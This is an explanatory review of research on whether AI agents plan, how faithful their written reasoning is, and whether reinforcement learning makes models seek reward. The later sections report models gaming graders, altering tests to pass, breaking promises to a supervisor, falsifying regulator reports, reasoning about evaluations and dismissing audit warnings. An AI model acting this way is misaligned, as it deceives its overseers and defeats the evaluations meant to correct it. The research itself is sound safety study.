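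Other models choose more sensibly. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did about 80 per cent of its reasoning in code on logic puzzles, about 20 per cent on competition maths and about 10 per cent on the creativity task. That suits the tasks well, but the model had been given two examples of each type, which may partly explain its choices.

Reinforcement learning should produce better choices than imitation because it scores their results. Imitation rewards a model for reproducing the opening in the example, regardless of whether another would have worked better. With GRPO, suppose four of eight attempts at a base 7 question start with "Okay" and succeed, and the other four start with "To" and fail. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, so the model becomes more likely to start with "Okay" and backtrack on similar questions. But if all eight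 attempts at an easy question succeed, every advantage is zero, even if half of them are ten times as long as they need to be. A reward for right answers alone can therefore teach a model to think longer where that helps, but it does little to discourage extra thinking that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

The result could still be a heuristic, though a better one. A model might have learned to check its work when it sees an unusual number base, without estimating how much a check would help. An experimenter can test this by applying outcome revaluation to the reasoning itself. The experimenter would keep the base 7 question unchanged but tell the model that a rough answer will do, or that every extra sentence delays someone who is waiting. A model that deliberates because it predicts a better result should cut its reasoning short on the first try, while one that responds to how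 the question looks should keep checking as before.

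## Whether planning takes place in the written reasoning or inside the network

An agent that books the cheapest flight may first write that the user wants to save money. The sentence is evidence of an explicit goal only if it contributed to the choice. If the agent was already going to pick the lowest price out of trained habit, it would have booked the same flight whatever it wrote, and the goal in its chain of thought would not explain why it acted.

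Written reasoning can relate to an agent's action in three ways. It can compute the choice, as when an agent can find the best flight only by listing ten fares and arrival times and comparing them. It can report a choice that the network made internally before writing anything, and give the real reasons. Or it can accompany a fixed response with reasons that played no part in producing it. In the third case, the real cause could be a habit or a goal that the text doesn't mention, so whether the agent was pursuing a goal remains an open question.

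Two tests help to show whether written reasoning computes the answer, reports computation inside the network, or is decoration. In the hint test, researchers add a known influence on the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, which helps to separate reports from decoration. In the removal test, they delete part of the reasoning and check whether the answer stays the same, which helps to identify reasoning that the network uses to compute the answer. The removal test can't distinguish an honest report from decoration, because in both cases the network can reach the answer without the text.

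### Hints that change the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual form of the hint test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint may be a claim that a Stanford professor favours that option, a claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, or a planted answer key. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. A second model then judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

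Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim about their own earlier answer.

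These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, who used the same kinds of hint in 2025, found acknowledgement in 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) puts R1's rate at 59 per cent, and Young's own figure is 74.8 per cent. Young attributes the gap with Chen and colleagues to blunter hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement used in judging. Two methods of judging the same responses from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave rates of 68.3 and 98.9 per cent.

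Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they suggest that training on reasoning makes models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the hint's influence 7 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for R1. But this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning for longer.

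Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, came closer to separating them by testing OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes copies from successive stages of training. They gave each copy the same 100 questions with an answer planted as a hint, both with and without reasoning. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each copy chose the planted answer than it did with no hint. The last column covers the cases where the model reasoned and followed the hint, and gives the share in which it didn't acknowledge doing so, corrected for chance.

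| Latest stage of training | Hint-following with reasoning | Hint-following without reasoning | Unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 19 | 30 | 43% |
| Learning from preferred responses | 11 | 9 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 7 | 19 | 51% |

With the weights fixed, reasoning made the model follow the hint less after imitation training and after reinforcement learning, but not after preference training. In the transcripts, the imitation-trained model often derived the right answer, noticed that the key disagreed, and openly deferred to the key. After preference training, it tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present the result as its own, which may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following when the model could reason but increased it when the model had to answer at once, while the rate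 at which it acknowledged the hint hardly changed. These results cover one model family and one kind of hint, so other training recipes may have different effects.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

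A model's final answer may leave out influences that its chain of thought mentions. Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought, but in only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers that followed. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93 per cent and zero. The explanation in an agent's final message is therefore much weaker evidence about its reasons than its chain of thought.

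### Removing and corrupting steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the removal test to 16 large models on up to six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and solving school maths problems. They asked a model to think step by step and split its reasoning into sentences. They then deleted one sentence at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. The necessity of the steps is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also showed the model the question with only one sentence at a time. The sufficiency of the steps is the share of sentences that recovered the original answer. The table gives both percentages for some of the models.

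| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion weights | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

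Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning makes the steps matter, but the data do not support either conclusion well.

The low scores are ambiguous because the question stays in the prompt. If a review calls a film "very, very slow", a model can classify it as negative whichever sentence of analysis is missing. Low necessity shows that the model can answer without a sentence, but it may still have relied on that sentence the first time. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning about a single review, but the model needs only one alternative, which is to reread the review.

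The high scores have a different problem, because faulty scoring may have inflated them. Given a review and one sentence of its own analysis, o4-mini recovered its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time, although guessing between the two possible answers would recover it about half the time. Most likely, many responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read, which would also inflate necessity if the program counted a missing answer as a changed one. Elsewhere in the study, on a task about news topics, fixing the program that extracted answers had already cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

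The claim about reinforcement learning also depends on doubtful classifications of the models. The two R1 models in the study are distilled, so they learned to reason by imitation. Basu and Chakraborty class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, while Young lists it as trained by reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also infer from how Grok-4's reasoning mode behaved in the test that it was not trained by reinforcement learning, which makes the argument circular.

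Testing reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time can also miss reasoning that matters as a whole. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 solved 96 per cent of the maths problems with reasoning and 2 per cent without, yet deleting one sentence changed only 1.4 per cent of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that writing out the reasoning helps but no single sentence is essential. This is plausible because a solution often restates its intermediate results. But Kimi scored only 3 per cent without reasoning on the two-way review task, which again suggests missing answers.

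Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a sharper test. They took solutions that had reached the right answer, changed one step (turning a 2 into a 7, for instance), cut off everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

Google's Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths, 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of error. Changing a number in a multi-step arithmetic problem from BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time, about 16 times the rate for the same kind of change in school maths. Human raters judged that the scoring overstated the overall BIG-Bench Hard figure, but in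 their own sample that figure was still higher than the other two.

A 7-billion-weight distilled version of R1 followed the errors much less often, between 2.7 and 16.8 per cent of the time. It may still have used the written reasoning, since a model that corrects a wrong step or silently checks it is using the text. Researchers can't easily tell whether a model noticed an error or ignored it. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to the judge, the share of Gemma's correct continuations that counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. The test does show that, on hard problems, written steps can drive the answers of small models.

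### Problems too hard to solve silently

A language model does a fixed amount of internal computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Emmons and colleagues used this point in 2025 to respond to evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the Emmons group argued that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, so the hint's influence may not appear in the chain of thought, but that the model has to work through a sufficiently complex hint in writing.

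To test this, Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models simple and complex hints. A simple hint states the wrong answer, while a complex one has to be decoded. For example, a complex hint might give the answer's position as (X + D) mod 4, where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C. The models often followed the simple hints without saying so. They followed the complex ones little more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the decoding.

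Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. All 11 followed simple hints at least sometimes. The most transparent models followed them without acknowledgment 3 percentage points more often than chance, and GPT-5.5 did so 38 points more often. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's excess fell to 5 points, and most of the others were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed them.

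A model might ignore a complex hint because it cannot decode the hint silently, or because writing out the steps makes it less likely to cheat. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much writing out the steps improved each model's ability to decode various hints. On multiplication of large numbers, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. One model may therefore need to write out its reasoning for a problem that another can solve silently, and evidence about one model soon becomes a poor guide to its successors.

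The models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it internally. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that training has entrenched this habit, and warn that the habit could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning.

The argument from difficulty is sound for the computation, but it doesn't cover the goal that the computation serves. A travel agent program may need to write out a long comparison to find the cheapest route through five cities, in which case deleting the comparison would change the booking. Written steps like these are good evidence of planning, but the decision to look for the cheapest route could still be a trained habit. Testing for that would require outcome revaluation.

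### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some planning takes place without any written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Internal features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these features at the line break and activated another, the line ended differently. The same change elsewhere had no effect. So the model had a candidate ending in advance, and that ending influenced the words leading up to it.

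*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes two conditions for planning inside the network. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead there. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first choose "an" rather than "a". Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones planned better by this definition. In couplets, the larger models often identified a rhyme early, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

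Finding information about a future word inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, but when they altered that activity, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on it. By contrast, *What's the plan?*, which used simpler methods than the Claude study, reports that altering internal activity could change the chosen rhyme, or the answer to a question, across many models.

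Preparing a rhyme a few words ahead is planning on a small scale, and a network could do it from a tendency to prepare rhymes, without any further goal. But these experiments show that a network can represent an outcome and choose earlier words to suit it without first writing the outcome down. An agent with no chain of thought may therefore still be planning.

### What broad competence requires

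*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Such a model gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will lead to state $s'$.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe how the agent acts under different goals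 can then work out an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and observing which it attempts. For example, the spaceship in the two-step task reaches planet X with probability 0.7. If the agent can bet on landing there either more than 60 times in 100 flights or 60 times or fewer, a competent agent bets on more than 60. Raising the threshold until the agent changes its bet shows roughly what probability of reaching X it acts on.

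For this ship and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound guarantees an error below about 0.22 if the agent can handle 11 subgoals, and below about 0.07 if it can handle 101. With 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 90 per cent, the bound is still about 0.20. An agent that pursues long goals must therefore predict accurately, even if it often fails. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing useful about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it does so perfectly. Such an agent can manage with trained responses alone.

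The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds at many long and varied goals while its behaviour carries no information about what its actions lead to. It does not establish where the predictions are or whether the agent consults them. A language model agent's behaviour includes the effects of its chain of thought, so the predictions could be in its weights, in the text it writes, or partly in each. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem. A further limitation is that agents working in real software rarely see the full state, and the software keeps changing.

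### A map and a plan in the maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for internal predictions of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B and measured how well the model pursued its goal. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes with no loops. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the model made 10 attempts at each of 10 random grids. The researchers used the A* search algorithm to find the shortest routes and check whether each move was optimal.

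The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes do not make a maze harder, and none significantly affected the model's performance. A model that relied on a habit such as heading right and down would have failed on many of these variants.

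The goal-like objects that distracted the model were keys. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal on every attempt. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up on 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, and the model took the one with a useless key on 67.3 per cent of attempts. It reached the goal on 71.4 per cent of attempts in this maze, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys mean progress.

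The researchers also trained probes, which are small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe predicted what each square of the grid contained. It was right about 75 per cent of the time using activity from just before the model began to reason, but only about 60 per cent afterwards. The decoded maps were blurred, with walls often missing, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

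Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better before reasoning, though it got the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses. The model therefore seems to have had a rough map and part of a route before it wrote anything, and reasoning then shifted its internal activity towards the next move. The written reasoning looks more like part of the computation than a report of a finished plan.

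Some of the model's mistakes also fit what it seemed to believe about the maze. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the map the probe decoded. Chance accounts for some of this, since there are only four directions and often two of them are optimal. A wrong turn can come from a poor map as well as from weak pursuit of the goal, and this distinction matters when measuring how fully agents use their abilities.

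To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model named its move. Replacing activity in a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes therefore show that information about the maze and the route was present before the model reasoned, but not that the model chose its moves using it.

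## Whether reasoning serves the instruction or the expected reward

A model that plans ahead may be planning for something other than what the user asked for. Graders usually reward a model for following its instructions, so a model that aims to follow the instruction and one that aims for a high score will behave differently only when the two conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes such a case. An unreleased version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

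This is an example of reward-seeking, a term that Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research use only to the extent that a model represents its grader. They also count a monitor that checks the model in use as a grader. A single answer is weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model might follow any conspicuous rule in its prompt. Outcome revaluation is a better test. It changes what the model believes the grader rewards but keeps the user's request the same. If the model chooses its answer to get a better score, the answer should change.

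### What reward leaves behind

Researchers disagree about whether to expect reinforcement learning to produce reward-seeking. Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argues that reward mostly strengthens whatever an agent was doing when it scored well. If a developer rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, Turner argues, the reward strengthens routines for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away, and the trained robot runs those routines. He thinks it is usually wrong to treat the reward as a measure of how good a tidy room is, which a clever robot would then try to maximise. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

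An agent can collect a lot of reward without representing it. A boat-racing program from 2016 learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count such cases as reward-seeking, because the program had no representation of a grader.

Joe Carlsmith (2023) and Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) discuss models that know they are in training and aim for whatever the training process rewards. The main reason to expect such models is that this strategy works on almost every training task. For example, some programming tasks might reward short code and others thorough comments. A habit of writing short code raises reward on the first kind and lowers it on the second, while a tendency to work out what the grader rewards raises it on both. Over thousands of varied tasks, training could strengthen that tendency more consistently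 than any particular habit.

A participant in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects to Turner's claim by pointing to meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns from experience. For example, a model trained on many unfamiliar slot machines may learn to try each one, track its payouts and settle on the best. Such a model uses reward as information and acts to get more of it.

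These positions conflict less than they seem to. The mechanism Turner describes could strengthen a routine for working out what a grader rewards, just as it strengthens a routine for finding rubbish. A language model also learns about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text before this training begins, so it already has the concepts that such a routine needs.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

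To see whether a model follows a grader's preference, Højmark and colleagues first fine-tune it on invented documents that teach it the preference, so the test itself doesn't have to mention graders. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

They began with preferences about programming style that don't affect whether a program works. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching an error and letting the program stop. For each preference of each authority, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and research papers. In one, a video tutorial script, OpenAI's graders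 treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models respond, because a model could copy a response it had read about. Withdrawing the levers was a similar precaution in the experiment with rats and lithium chloride. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but it neither demonstrates nor rewards the choice that this experiment tests.

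Changing one authority's preference at a time did not work, because in early trials models adopted a style to much the same extent whichever authority preferred it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used list comprehensions. A model whose only goal is to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever graders reward. The final method therefore always pairs the grader with another authority that has the opposite preference. This other authority is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law that the researchers expected to matter least.

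One copy of the model then learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, while an identical copy learns the reverse. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often they use list comprehensions. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate of a feature $f$ in the copy that learned that the grader $G$ prefers it and the rival $D$ prefers the opposite. The grader gap is

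$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the copy taught that the grader prefers list comprehensions uses them in 90 per cent of its programs, and the other copy uses them in 20 per cent. The gap is 90 − 20 = +70 points, so the model follows the grader's preference. If it followed users' preferences instead, the two rates would be swapped and the gap would be −70. A model that used list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time whatever it had been taught would have a gap of 0.

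A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model has a fixed habit, though. A model that sides with the grader half the time and with users the other half would also have a gap of zero, as would one that failed to recall the documents while programming.

Percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100, so Højmark and colleagues usually convert the rates to log-odds before averaging over styles and tasks. In the example, the odds of a list comprehension are 9 to 1 in one copy and 1 to 4 in the other. The first odds are 36 times the second, so the gap in log-odds is the natural logarithm of 36, or about 3.6.

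### Models with known aims

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version followed the authority it had been trained to please. On list comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. On three other sets of programming tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that training moved the gap towards users without reversing it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a change in a model's gap is more informative than the gap's sign.

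Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to get high scores by altering the tests. The gap on list comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, rose from 33 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 points for Redwood's version, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This difference is consistent with Redwood's separate judgement that GPT-OSS-120B had internalised the training more strongly.

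A narrow habit of altering tests would not make a model respond to whether its grader rewards loops, and the invented documents never mention altering tests. The training therefore seems to have produced a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards. Comparing the same model before and after this training gives good evidence that reinforcement learning can cause reward-seeking, at least when exploiting the grader is rewarded.

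### The rise during o3's training

Exploiting tests is an extreme case, so Højmark and colleagues also measured four checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved partway through training) from an ordinary training run. These came from the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs per pair, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

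On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply become better at acting on whatever they had read, those gaps should have grown too. The rise in the grader's gap also appeared in plain percentages, not just in log-odds.

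The results varied a good deal between tasks. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, Højmark and colleagues estimated only a 17 per cent probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown. They do not know why the effect was weaker there.

Better recall of the documents might explain some of the rise. Among the longest fifth of the chains of thought on ten of the task sets, about 1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's mentioned the invented preferences, compared with 11 per cent of the latest checkpoint's. Among attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still appeared to grow. But on those ten sets, at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's attempts recalled them correctly, which is too few for a firm comparison.

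Training also seems to have made the models more likely to recall the grader during programming. They mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, even though the documents gave each authority equal space. A model that associates the grader with double quotation marks might use them without predicting that they will earn a better score. The gap alone isn't enough to distinguish such an association from explicit pursuit of the score.

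### Honesty that depends on who rewards it

Programming style is a harmless choice, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice about honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then worked on a programming task that they could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often they broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts per condition.

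| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before learning from the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was supposed to reward it. By the late checkpoint, the choice depended much more on which authority wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

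In one chain of thought, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would run its tests and fail an honest refusal, so it made the promise and broke it. The model compared the likely results of two actions and took the one it expected to score well, which goes beyond association. The researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

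### Reasoning about the test itself

The same training run also changed what the model wrote about its own situation. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often the model reasoned about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. They call this metagaming, after tabletop players who choose moves using knowledge from outside the game. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can consider what a grader will reward and then ignore it.

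Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the share of attempts at these tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

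In Log Falsification, the test with the regulator's reports, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The rise therefore doesn't seem to come from the model writing more and having more chances to mention a grader. This points to a change that training made in the weights. Similarly, when Højmark and colleagues examined the grader gap in chains of thought of similar length, the late checkpoint still sided with the grader more than the early one did.

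The reasoning also depended on the consequences described in the task. In one version of a test, the model read that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. In another version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the version where a high score blocked deployment. A fixed response to the word "evaluation" would have appeared in both versions, so the model seems to have been responding to the incentive.

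More reasoning about reward did not always change a model's behaviour. In one test, the model was asked to fill in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then give a copy to a safety board that could refuse the upgrades. Over training, the model considered a wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded. How often it acted against its developers' intentions fluctuated, with no significant net change. A model can also guess wrongly what the grader wants. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model may recognise an alignment test but conclude that it must obey harmful instructions to pass.

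### After safety training

OpenAI gave o3 further training, including alignment training, before releasing it. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released model on three tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not give rates of misaligned action for the impossible coding task, which tests whether a model claims to have solved a problem that has no solution.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned action, late checkpoint | Misaligned action, released o3 |
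|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Alignment training did not remove metagaming in general. Even the large fall in Log Falsification is hard to interpret, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to report honestly for the right reasons or was still reasoning about the grader without writing it down.

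Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. Both may be too low, since the reviewers checked only the cases that an automatic filter had flagged.

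Most of this evidence comes from one training run, but there are signs of similar changes elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in more recent runs at OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues collect related findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match. A monitor of its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

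*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the contrastive experiments, cautions that Anthropic's findings concern awareness of a grader and do not measure reward-seeking directly. Still, reward fell after the representation was suppressed, which suggests that the representation helped Claude Fable 5 score well.

### A hint against an instruction

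If a model gave 4 when asked for an odd number only because the data block was conspicuous, it should follow other conspicuous hints just as readily. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple game that tests this. A hint in the prompt attaches a reward to odd numbers, against the user's instructions. The experimenters vary the hint's wording. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model, but not when the number was labelled "cost" or "loss". Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". Its response therefore depended on whether the label described something desirable.

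The late checkpoint also worked hard to find out what the game rewarded. The experimenters wrote one version of the hint in an obscure programming language that is very hard to read. The checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

Stronger warnings in the prompt did not stop the behaviour completely. The checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time when told that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. It was somewhat sensitive to the stated chance of an audit, but sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. When told that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

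An agent that explicitly pursues reward should change its behaviour when the likely consequences change, so this persistence could be a sign of habit. Training may have given the model a strong tendency to follow anything that looks like a reward, whether or not doing so will be rewarded. Disbelief could produce the same behaviour, since a model that thinks the warning is false has no reason to change its choice. The chains of thought that dismiss the warning are consistent with disbelief, but a model could also write such a dismissal to justify a response that was already fixed.

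### More deliberation with the same weights

None of these experiments varied reasoning effort alone, so they give much better evidence about training than about deliberation. Højmark and colleagues came closest to that comparison in a version of the contrastive test that put the opposing preferences directly in the prompt. Without further instructions, the models often ignored the preferences and just wrote the program. They were much more likely to reason about the conflict when told to think through what each authority wanted. Deliberation can therefore lead a model to consider the grader's wishes without any change to its weights.

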